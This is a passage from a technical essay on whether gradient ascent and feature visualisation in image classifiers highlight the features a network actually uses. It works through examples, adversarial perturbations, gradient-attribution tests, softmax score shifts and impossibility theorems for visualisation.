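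These theorems guarantee that the ascent changes the output, but they don't establish which features it changes. In a wide two-layer network with random weights, the gradient looks much like random noise. The most sensitive 1% of input features would then hold only about 8% of the gradient's squared length, so a single step could succeed as an attack and still fail the top-k version of the claim.

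### When the most sensitive input stops moving

Smooth functions can also reverse the order. Take

f(a, b) = 4a − 4a² + b − 0.25b²

and start at (0, 0), where the gradient is (4, 1). The response is four times as sensitive to a as to b. With a step size of 0.1, plain ascent gives the following displacements.

| Steps | Displacement (a, b) | Share of squared displacement on a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.400, 0.100) | 94% |
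| 2 | (0.480, 0.195) | 86% |
| 5 | (0.500, 0.452) | 55% |
| 6 | (0.500, 0.530) | 47% |
| 20 | (0.500, 1.283) | 13% |
| Limit | (0.5, 2) | 6% |

The ranking reverses at the sixth step. In the limit, the input that was four times as sensitive has moved a quarter as far.

A formula shows why. If an input has initial derivative g_i, and its derivative falls by h_i for each unit it moves, then its displacement after K steps is

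d_i = (g_i / h_i) (1 − (1 − ηh_i)^K)

Early on, this change is approximately ηK g_i, which is proportional to the sensitivity. After many steps it approaches g_i/h_i, the distance to the peak, provided that ηh_i is below 2. That distance is 4/8 = 0.5 for a and 1/0.5 = 2 for b. So a, which has the steeper slope but the nearer peak, changes more than b in a short ascent and less in a long one.

The short-path bound is consistent with these results. With β = 8 and ‖g‖ = 4.12, the bound on the relative error after two steps is 80%, and the actual error is 39%. By the time the order reverses, the bound has passed 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

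The claim also fails under a more generous definition of sensitivity, the largest rise in the response that each input can produce on its own. Inputs a and b each raise the response by 1 on the way to the peak, so they are equally important by this measure, yet b moves four times as far. Someone who inspected the final image would conclude that the unit is mostly sensitive to b, which is false under both measures.

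However, if h_i is the same for every input, all the displacements slow down by the same factor and their proportions never change. This happens when gradient ascent starts from a blank image and maximizes a linear class score minus a penalty on squared pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues used the same penalty and starting point, but their class score came from a deep network.

Running the ascent in different coordinates would not change its limit here. As *Feature Visualization* explains, transforming the gradient changes how fast the ascent moves in each direction but not where the peaks are, although it can affect which of several peaks the ascent reaches. This example has only one peak, so any version of the method that runs to convergence ends at (0.5, 2).

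Practical runs tend to fall between the two extremes. A run of 2,560 Adam steps is far too long for the short-path guarantee to plausibly apply. But Olah and colleagues also found that results kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and took this as a sign that the ascent had slowed down rather than converged. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the aim as finding a local maximum, but leave the step size and the number of updates to the user. In the example, that choice alone decides which of the two inputs appears to matter more. An image from partway through the ascent reflects both slope and distance, and a viewer can't tell in what proportions.

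### Ascent that converges to the most sensitive direction

In one setting, repeated gradient steps concentrate on the features a network is most sensitive to, and this concentration increases with more steps. The setting involves a layer with many outputs and treats directions in input space as the features.

The *singular values* of a layer's Jacobian J, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ⋯, are the sensitivities of the layer to a set of input directions at right angles to one another, v₁, v₂ and so on. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the input change v of fixed size that makes Jv largest, because such a change should disturb the rest of the network. If they measure both sizes by ordinary distance, the answer is the top singular vector, v₁, and the classical *power method* finds it:

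v ← JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1

Each round multiplies the part of v along direction v_i by σ_i². Suppose the singular values are 3 and 1 and the search starts halfway between the two directions. After one round the parts are in the ratio 9 to 1, and after two rounds 81 to 1. The share of squared length on v₁, the most sensitive direction, rises from 50% to 98.8% and then to 99.98%. For this to work, the start must have some part along v₁, and σ₁ must be larger than σ₂. The closer σ₂ is to σ₁, the more rounds it takes.

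Khrulkov and Oseledets needed a more general version because they wanted to cap the change to each pixel. They also wanted one pattern that would disturb many images, so they stacked the Jacobians of 64 photographs into one matrix. Storing this matrix would have taken about 30 terabytes for one layer, but the method uses only products with J and its transpose, which software can compute without forming the matrix. The resulting patterns changed the predicted class of 44% to 60% of 50,000 test photographs, depending on the network, while altering no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255.

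They noticed that some patterns looked surprisingly like Olah and colleagues' feature visualisations of an early, edge-detecting layer. This is suggestive, but resemblances between pictures have misled people before. The experiments also show that a layer's sensitivity is not the same as the sensitivity of the final decision. In the network VGG-16, a pattern with a singular value of 1,166 changed the class of 52% of images, while a pattern from another layer, with a singular value of 2,200, changed only 39%.

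Roth and colleagues connect the power method to an ordinary adversarial attack, *projected gradient ascent*, which pulls the image back into a small ball around the original after every step. They prove that the two procedures make identical updates under these conditions:

- The objective is the size of the change in all the class scores, ‖f(x*) − f(x)‖, where x is the original image and x* the altered one.
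- The whole ball lies within one ReLU cell, so J is constant.
- The step size tends to infinity, so that after the pull back to the ball, nothing remains of the previous position except its effect on the new gradient.
- The limits on the input change and the output change are both L1, L2 or L∞, in any combination.

If a round of the attack starts from the change εv, the class scores have changed by εJv. When both limits are L2, the gradient of the size of this score change is proportional to JᵀJv. An infinitely long step in that direction, projected back onto the ball of radius ε, gives ε times JᵀJv rescaled to unit length, which is one round of the power method. The attack has to start from a random point in the ball because the objective has no slope at the original image, where nothing has changed yet.

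With L2 limits, an exact match requires an infinite step size, but convergence does not. A finite step keeps some of the old position, so each round multiplies the part along v_i by 1 plus a multiple of σ_i². The part along v₁ still comes to dominate, but more slowly.

For some other limits, the two procedures match but may both stop at a point that isn't the true maximum. Roth and colleagues list three combinations for which finding the true maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. One of them caps the change to each pixel and measures the change in the output by Euclidean distance. Suppose JᵀJ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Starting from (1, −0.6), both procedures move to (1, −1) and stay there, where the squared change in the output is 2, although it is 6 at (1, 1).

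Real attacks violate the conditions because they take finite steps and cross cell borders. But Roth and colleagues found that ten-step attacks on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, aligned strongly with the top singular directions and progressively less with lower-ranked ones. The attacks matched the theory well beyond a single cell, as long as J stayed roughly constant. Adversarially trained networks were much more linear around test images than ordinary networks, so their J stayed roughly constant over a longer distance.

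Networks differ in how clearly one direction stands out as the most sensitive. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) reports that one of its four models, Barlow Twins, has a flat spectrum of singular values, which means it is about equally sensitive in many directions. The power method would then pick out a direction slowly, and that direction would be barely more sensitive than many others. By contrast, *Neural Expansion* (2026) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 in which typically only 10 to 15 singular values are clearly above zero, although the input has 3,072 values.

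### Why the result does not carry over to a single unit

Feature visualisation usually raises one number, the response of a unit. The Jacobian of a single number is a single row, the gradient itself. It has one non-zero singular value, ‖g‖, and the matching direction is g. The power method arrives there in one round and then stays put, so all it establishes is that the gradient is the direction of steepest ascent. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that for a single output with a cap on each pixel, their method reduces to taking the sign of the gradient, a well-known attack from Goodfellow and colleagues. (They print p = 1 for this case, but their own formula requires p = ∞.)

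Plain gradient ascent on a linear unit adds the same vector at every step, so the strong input among 10,000 weak ones receives 20% of the squared displacement whether ascent runs for one step or a thousand. In the power method, the strong directions' share grows with each round because they are multiplied by more than the weak ones.

A unit that reads from a layer does inherit something from the layer's sensitivities. If the unit takes a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, with weights w, its gradient is

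Jᵀw = σ₁(w · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(w · u₂)v₂ + ⋯

where u_i is the direction in which the layer's output moves when the input moves along v_i. Each direction counts according to the layer's sensitivity and also according to how much the unit uses it. With singular values of 3 and 1, and a unit for which w · u₁ is 0.1 and w · u₂ is 0.995, only 8% of the squared displacement falls on the direction to which the layer is most sensitive. This is the correct result for that unit, which mostly ignores v₁. Roth and colleagues give the same reason for why training against one-step attacks protects poorly against longer ones. The loss function fixes a direction in the space of class scores, and that direction is generally not u₁.

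The formula gives a modest guarantee when all but a few singular values are close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network from *Neural Expansion*, the first step for almost any class score must fall nearly entirely on the top 15 directions, because the other terms are close to zero. But ten class scores can have gradients in at most ten independent directions anyway. The top 15 directions also come from the network's derivatives at one image, so they may change from image to image and may not look like anything a person would recognize.

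Among the common explanation methods, DeepDream's whole-layer objective is the exception because its changes can compound. The objective is half the sum of a layer's squared responses, and its gradient is Jᵀh, where h is the list of current responses. On a linear layer, each step multiplies the part of h along u_i by 1 + ησ_i², and the next gradient is computed from the updated h.

In the earlier example, one of the layer's responses is 1 and rises by 3 per unit of x₁, and the other is 6 and rises by 1 per unit of x₂. With a step size of 0.1, the displacement changes as follows.

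| Steps | Displacement (x₁, x₂) | Share of squared displacement on x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.30, 0.60) | 20% |
| 2 | (0.87, 1.26) | 32% |
| 3 | (1.95, 1.99) | 49% |
| 4 | (4.01, 2.78) | 67% |

The more sensitive input, x₁, overtakes at the fourth step, and its share keeps growing towards 100%. For a linear layer whose responses have some part along u₁, this always happens eventually, however small that part is. A longer run makes the claim more accurate here, but made it less accurate for the quadratic function.

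A real DeepDream layer is linear only within a cell, and the image would leave its cell quickly because the calculated displacement grows exponentially. In the example, the response grows from 1 to 13 in four steps. The layer and the photograph determine whether displacement along the most sensitive direction outgrows displacement along the others by enough before J changes, and we can't predict this from the proof for the linear case.

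## Do the input gradients of trained networks point to the features the networks use?

After a short enough ascent, the displacement is nearly proportional to the input gradient at the starting image. The displacement therefore explains the model only if large gradients mark features the model uses. In trained networks, gradients are often large in parts of the image that don't affect the prediction, and they can be close to zero on the object that determines it. But a gradient that looks like noise may still be accurate, because networks learn from patterns people cannot see.

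### Retraining on the pixels with the largest gradients

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested what they call assumption (A), that input values with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than those with smaller ones. Blanking out pixels and watching the accuracy fall would be a poor test, because a network may fail on a half-blank image simply because it has never seen one. Their test, DiffROAR, trains new networks on the blanked images instead:

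1. Train a network. For each image, rank the input values by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
2. Make two copies of the dataset. In one, keep the top k% of values in each image and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

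A positive score supports the assumption, and a random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the values with small gradients are more informative about the class.

| Images | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive | Positive, and higher |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | About the same as a random ranking | Positive |
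| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

Three other convolutional networks scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points at k = 20% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. Adversarial training raised these scores to roughly 15.

DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, a weakness that Shah and colleagues acknowledge. If a new network learns from pixels that the original ignored, the score describes the dataset rather than the original network. The test also fails when every pixel reveals the class on its own, because all rankings then score 0. Masking breaks up any pattern that spans neighbouring pixels, so it could destroy a pattern that the network relies on heavily.

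### Images with a known answer

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of every image is known. Each image is a stack of two blocks, each 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

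The trained networks were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks relied on the digit. Yet their input gradients highlighted both blocks after ordinary training, and highlighted only the digit after adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to *feature leakage*, where the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features appear in other images. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it highlighted the digit and not the null block. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten. Other heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, also showed feature leakage.

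The gradient may still describe the network correctly here. Drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the score, and Shah and colleagues accept that the gradients reflect such hypothetical changes. They object that a user would take the highlighted null block to be relevant to the prediction. If gradient ascent drew faint strokes in the null block, users could make the same mistake about them, as they could about the school-bus changes to the iguana photograph.

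### A theorem about feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting. An input consists of d blocks of numbers, and its class y is +1 or −1. Every block contains random noise of length at most η. One block, chosen at random from the first half, also contains y times a fixed pattern of length 1, so the second half contains only noise.

The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLUs. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which has the largest possible minimum margin (how far an answer is from being wrong) for weights of a fixed size. The theorem is that if η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient at every input has the same non-zero length on each block in the first half and is zero on the second half.

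An example with ten blocks of one number each and no noise shows why. Every input has nine zeros and a single +1 or −1 in one of the first five places. The classifier in the proof depends on the input only through the sum of those five numbers, so its derivatives with respect to them are equal. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore puts 20% of the squared displacement on the number that determines the class and 80% on the other four, which are zero. Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these data and also found equal gradients.

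The theorem proves that such a classifier exists, but not that every training run finds it, and it does not cover deeper networks. It is also compatible with the claim that gradient ascent changes the features a model is sensitive to. This classifier is equally sensitive to all five numbers, so the top five features should receive 100% of the squared displacement, and they do. However, the theorem shows that this classifier's gradient cannot be read as a record of what determined its output for a particular input.

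Shah and colleagues could only conjecture that adversarial training produces a classifier in which each hidden unit depends on one number and stays off until that number's absolute value exceeds 1/3. The gradient would then be nonzero only for the number that determines the class. But it would also fail to show how the classifier responds to larger changes in the other numbers. If the number that determines the class is 1, raising another number from 0 to 1 would increase the response two thirds as much as raising the 1 to 2, even though the derivative for the number at 0 is 0.

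### Class scores are not fixed by the predictions

Class scores are a common target for gradient ascent, and they have a separate problem. A classifier usually turns its scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if we add the same function of the input, g(x), to every score:

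exp(f_i + g) / Σ exp(f_j + g) = exp(g) exp(f_i) / (exp(g) Σ exp(f_j)) = p_i

The probabilities, predictions and training loss stay the same for every possible image. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, where g can be any function. For any function h, we can choose g = h − f₁, which makes the first class's score equal to h.

Suppose a two-class model has scores 3x₁ and 0, so its probabilities depend only on x₁. Adding 100x₂ to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. But the gradient of the first score becomes (3, 100), so a step of gradient ascent on that score puts 99.9% of the squared displacement on x₂, which has no effect on any prediction.

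| Target of the ascent | Effect of adding g to every class score |
|---|---|
| One class score | The gradient changes by ∇g |
| Class probability, or its logarithm | None |
| Training loss | None |
| Difference between two class scores | None, because g cancels |
| Neuron, channel or direction in a hidden layer | None, if g enters only at the output |

The gradient of the logarithm of a probability is ∇f_i − Σ p_j ∇f_j. The shift adds ∇g to both terms, because the probabilities sum to 1, so it cancels. But ascent on a probability can succeed by lowering other classes' scores, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score. The difference between two scores has the same drawback and also requires choosing a competing class.

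*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. After an alteration of this kind, heatmaps based on the scores highlighted the upper left corner of the image for every class, while heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. The problem may also arise without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs near an image but very different score gradients.

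The training loss does not determine g, so it is puzzling that score gradients in ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that exp(f_i) acts as a rough, unintended model of how likely each image is within class i. Gradient ascent on the score would then move towards the images that are most likely under this model. They tested the idea by training versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with different penalties, running gradient ascent on class scores from random inputs, and using a separately trained classifier to identify the resulting pictures.

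| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Ascent pictures identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Penalty that improves the implicit model | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Penalty that worsens the implicit model | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The last network is only three percentage points less accurate than the first at classifying photographs, but its pictures are far harder to identify. Picture quality therefore depends on something that accuracy barely reflects. These penalties also change the predictions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of g. Srinivas and Fleuret nevertheless advise against using score gradients to interpret classifiers.

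The shift cannot fully explain the DiffROAR results. Shah and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 with gradients of the loss, which the shift does not affect. Ordinary networks again had negative scores for k below 30%.

### Saturation

A response that has levelled off, and so has almost no gradient, is *saturated*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found that saturation is common in GoogLeNet. They took 30 random photographs and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its normal level. The probability of the predicted class flattened for every photograph, and for most it flattened at about 20% of normal brightness. The class scores and the activity in intermediate layers also levelled off, so softmax's upper limit of 1 doesn't fully explain the flattening.

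One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which the network identified with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network evidently did not need them. In darkened copies of the photograph, where the response was still rising steeply, the largest gradients were on the camera.

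When a response has saturated, gradient ascent can miss the feature that produced it. For example, let f = min(a, 1) + 0.01b, and start at a = 2 and b = 0. The response is 1, all of it due to a, but the gradient is (0, 0.01), so the ascent changes only b. If each step is the gradient times a constant, the displacement is small, which might warn the user. Methods that fix the length of each step, such as the one Satkiewicz and colleagues use, remove that warning because they scale a tiny gradient up to full length.

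Saturation matters most when the ascent starts from a photograph that the network already classifies confidently and raises the score of the same class. The displacement then shows which changes could still raise the score a little. An ascent from noise, or towards a different class, is more likely to start where the response isn't saturated.

### Differentiation amplifies rapid fluctuations

A term that hardly affects the response can also make the gradient large. Srinivas and Fleuret, for example, add ε sin(mx) to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10.

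*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses this effect by treating the response as a sum of waves. If the response contains the wave sin(2πωx), where x is one pixel's value, its slope contains 2πω cos(2πωx). Differentiation therefore multiplies each wave's amplitude by 2πω, which is largest for fast waves.

SmoothGrad has the opposite effect. It adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, averaging multiplies each wave by exp(−2π²σ²ω²), which removes the fast ones. The combined factor is

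2πω exp(−2π²σ²ω²)

and it is largest at ω = 1/(2πσ). The table gives the factor for three waves of equal strength.

| Noise σ | ω = 1 | ω = 10 | ω = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 63 | 628 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 52 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | about 0 | about 0 |

A different wave dominates at each noise level, so the choice of noise level determines which fluctuations the heatmap shows. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a similar filter for averages of squared gradients, but that derivation can't be right in general. Squares are never negative, so they can't cancel. For a single wave, the average squared slope approaches half the maximum squared slope as the noise grows, rather than 0.

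Fast waves can also stop gradient ascent early. If f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) and the ascent starts at x = 0 with very small steps, it stops at the top of the first wave, at about x = 0.00017, even though f keeps rising overall as x increases.

These frequencies describe how fast the response fluctuates as a pixel's value changes, whereas the spatial frequencies in a picture describe how quickly brightness varies from one pixel to the next. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a network with more rapid fluctuations also has gradients with more fine-grained spatial noise. Their proof uses a linear approximation around a single sharp change, so it is only a partial account of a full network. But their experimental results are consistent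 with it. When they replaced ReLUs with smoother versions and retrained, the gradients contained less fine-grained noise on each of the datasets they tried.

Researchers disagree about what this noise means. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of it was "essentially meaningless local variations in partial derivatives", because a pixel's derivatives varied widely between images that looked identical and that the network classified correctly. But they conceded that the noise might faithfully describe the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues favour this second view, arguing that the noise reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information and that smoothing produces an explanation of a different, smoother function.

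### Predicting the effect of a real change

The gradient's usefulness also depends on whether it predicts the effect of changes large enough to matter. Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, tested this for changes inside a network. An attention module multiplies each value in a layer by a weight, which strengthens some features and weakens others. They measured how switching the module on changes the classification margin, which is the correct class's score minus the strongest competitor's. They then compared this with the first-order prediction:

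predicted change = (gradient of the margin) · (change in the layer's values)

The prediction is exact if the change stays within a single region where the later layers are linear. The softmax shift does not affect the margin, because the margin is a difference between two scores.

Puhan and Priya used CIFAR-100, five convolutional networks and two kinds of attention module, SimAM and CBAM. When they switched only the last module in a network that had modules throughout, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.90 to 1.00. They also trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module at the end of one of its four stages.

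| Stage with the module | Correlation, SimAM | Correlation, CBAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 4 (latest) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gradient predicted the effect almost perfectly near the output, but at the first stage it did not help predict which images' margins would change more. A high correlation also does not guarantee that the predicted values are accurate. For CBAM at stage 2, the prediction had the right sign for 98.7% of images but was off by 14.4 on average.

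Pixels come before all four stages, so these results are a reason to doubt long extrapolations from an input gradient. However, the study did not change pixels or run gradient ascent, and the attention modules' changes are not chosen to follow the gradient. The study also did not hold the size of the change constant, so the early modules may have done worse partly because they made larger changes. About 30% to 36% of the later ReLUs switched on or off when the module was at stage 1, compared with about 8% at stage 4. Finally, the study tests only whether the gradient predicts a total effect. A gradient could predict the total effect well and still rank individual features badly, or rank them well at the image itself and fail further away, as in the short-path bound.

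### Noise that predicts the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that patterns which look like noise to people can be informative. They define a feature as any function φ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The class y is +1 or −1.

- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above 0, if it correlates with the class: E[y φ(x)] ≥ ρ.
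- It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above 0, if it still does after an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image: E[min over δ of y φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. To show that non-robust features are informative, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class t, and then relabelled it as t. To a person, the new dataset looks like the old one with wrong labels. They trained new networks on it and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

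| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, t fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because the visible content of its training images consistently pointed to the wrong class. The alterations came from the same kind of gradient steps as an ascent towards t, so they are similar to the displacements that people find unreadable, yet they contained enough information to train another network. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model while models rely on such features. In their view, methods that impose natural-looking structure on explanations hide features that the model uses.

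An unreadable displacement may therefore be correct, but the relative sizes of its components can still mislead. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points. Suppose the two clouds are centred on (1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), with standard deviations of 1 for the first input and 0.01 for the second. Both inputs are equally useful, with ρ = 0.71. If an adversary can move either input by 0.1, the first remains robustly useful, at 0.64, but the second's usefulness falls to −6.4. The best classifier uses the score x₁ + 100x₂, which gives both inputs equal influence across the data, but gradient ascent puts 99.99% of the squared displacement on x₂. The displacement correctly shows that the model uses the non-robust feature, but barely shows that the model relies equally on the robust one.

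Not every adversarial change involves an informative feature. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite another researcher's adversarial examples, from which a new network could not learn to classify photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a network should also be able to learn good general representations from them alone. That is a reasonable test of general usefulness, but it is stricter than an explanation needs, because a classifier may depend on a pattern that is useful for nothing else.

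A displacement that exploits a bug still shows accurately what raises the response. It misleads only if someone takes it to show what the network uses on ordinary photographs. The relabelling experiment offers a way to test whether displacements do more than exploit bugs. One could run the ascent from many photographs, each towards a randomly chosen class, label each result with that class, and train a new network on the results. If the new network classifies unaltered photographs well, the displacements contain patterns that are informative about the classes. This would test many displacements together, so it could not establish whether any single one was informative.

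## What do the impossibility theorems rule out?

Since 2022, several groups have proved that certain explanations cannot work for every model, no matter how someone computes or interprets them. These theorems limit what a user who knows little about a model can safely conclude from an explanation. None of them shows that gradient ascent changes the wrong features. The theorem closest to feature visualisation concerns how well someone can predict a unit's responses after seeing only the inputs that produce its strongest and weakest responses.

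### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues idealise feature visualisation by assuming that the search always finds both the input with the lowest response, x_min, and the input with the highest, x_max. The explanation consists of these two inputs and their responses, f_min and f_max. Real visualisations usually provide less information, because an ascent may stop on a lower peak and viewers rarely see the response values.

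A *decoder* is any rule that uses this explanation to predict the response to every other input. It could be a formula, a second network or a person. Geirhos and colleagues scale all inputs and responses to lie between 0 and 1, and score a decoder by its largest error over all possible inputs.

One decoder requires no insight. It always predicts the midpoint between the two extremes, so it is never wrong by more than half the range:

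|f(x) − (f_min + f_max)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee an error below half the function's range. For every decoder and every function f in a broad class, the class contains another function with the same extremes as f on which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range.

Two functions of one input show why. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and a maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. Function A stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. Function B starts rising at x = 0.2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

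| Input x | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response of B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The explanations are identical, so a decoder has to make the same prediction for A and B. At x = 0.5 the true responses are 0 and 1, and any single number is at least 0.5 away from one of them. Theorem 2 sets an easier task, which is to say whether a response is closer to the highest or the lowest. The same pair defeats every decoder, because at x = 0.5 the right answer is "lowest" for A and "highest" for B. (Both functions reach their extremes at many inputs, but tilting the flat stretches slightly would remove these ties and hardly change the gap.)

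### Which assumptions help

A and B are ordinary functions. Both consist of a few straight pieces and never decrease, and a small ReLU network can compute either. Geirhos and colleagues consider several things a user might know about the response in advance.

| What the user knows | Can the user predict the response, even roughly? | Can the user tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
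| Nothing | No | No |
| A neural network computes it | No | No |
| A trained neural network computes it | No | No |
| It never changes faster than a known rate L | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
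| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Convexity helps slightly because a convex function cannot rise above the straight line between its extremes. This reduces the error that nobody can rule out from half the range to a quarter.

The contrast between one input and several is the most relevant to gradient ascent. With one input, two points determine a line. With two inputs, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ are both lowest at (0, 0) and highest at (1, 1). The extremes do not reveal that one function is nine times as sensitive to x₁ and the other nine times as sensitive to x₂. (Geirhos and colleagues prove their result for extremes at the other two corners, and mistakenly treat a minimum at (0, 0) as a case where the user can recover the function.)

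Gradient ascent can distinguish these two functions. One step of size 0.1 from (0.5, 0.5) moves the input by (0.09, 0.01) for the first function and by (0.01, 0.09) for the second. If the ascent continues until both coordinates reach their limit of 1, the displacement is (0.5, 0.5) for both functions. So the theorem applies to the end point of a completed search, and an early displacement can contain information that the end point does not. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that their result for linear functions depends on the limits on the inputs. Without those limits, or with a suitable regulariser, the best input is proportional to the weights, as Erhan and colleagues found for first-layer units.

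A known limit L on the rate of change helps only if it is tight. A and B both climb at a rate of 3.33, so a user who knew that L was 2 could exclude them. The response at x = 0.5 would then have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the user could tell which extreme was closer for every input except those between 0.45 and 0.55. Image classifiers rarely change this slowly. If an adversarial change of at most 0.01 per pixel takes a class probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1, L is about 100. The half-range bound then applies whenever the two extremes differ by 0.02 or more in some pixel.

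### A network built to mislead

Someone can also build the problem into a full-sized network deliberately. The *fooling circuit* of Geirhos and colleagues combines a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture:

response = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

Here k is at least as large as any response of D or F. For a photograph, E = 1, so the left-hand term is 0 and the response equals F. For a synthetic picture, E = 0 and the response equals D. The combined unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every visualisation in the last layer of Inception-V1 in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

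Their proof that the circuit works assumes that an ascent never passes through anything resembling a photograph. This is plausible for an ascent from noise, and their classifier was right about 99.5% of the test images, which included pictures from intermediate steps. An ascent that starts from a photograph violates the assumption at the first step, where E = 1, so it would begin by strengthening the feathers. The circuit is a serious reason to be cautious about pictures made from noise, but this proof does not extend to displacements from photographs.

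### Showing people how to change an outcome

An explanation may also have a practical purpose, such as showing a rejected applicant what to change. Researchers call this *recourse*. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies explanations that assign one number to each input value. These include displacements, which are the differences between an original input and an altered one.

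They call such an explanation *recourse sensitive* if it points towards a good enough outcome whenever the user can reach one by moving at most a distance δ. The explanation's length does not matter. An explanation is continuous if it never jumps when the input changes very slightly. Their theorem is that, for any δ above 0 and almost any goal that depends on the model's output, some continuous model has no explanation that is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

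One of their examples is an automated check that a portrait photograph has enough contrast between the person and the background. Let d be the average brightness of the background minus that of the person. Suppose the check accepts d ≤ −0.2 or d ≥ 0.2, and the person can change d by at most 0.3.

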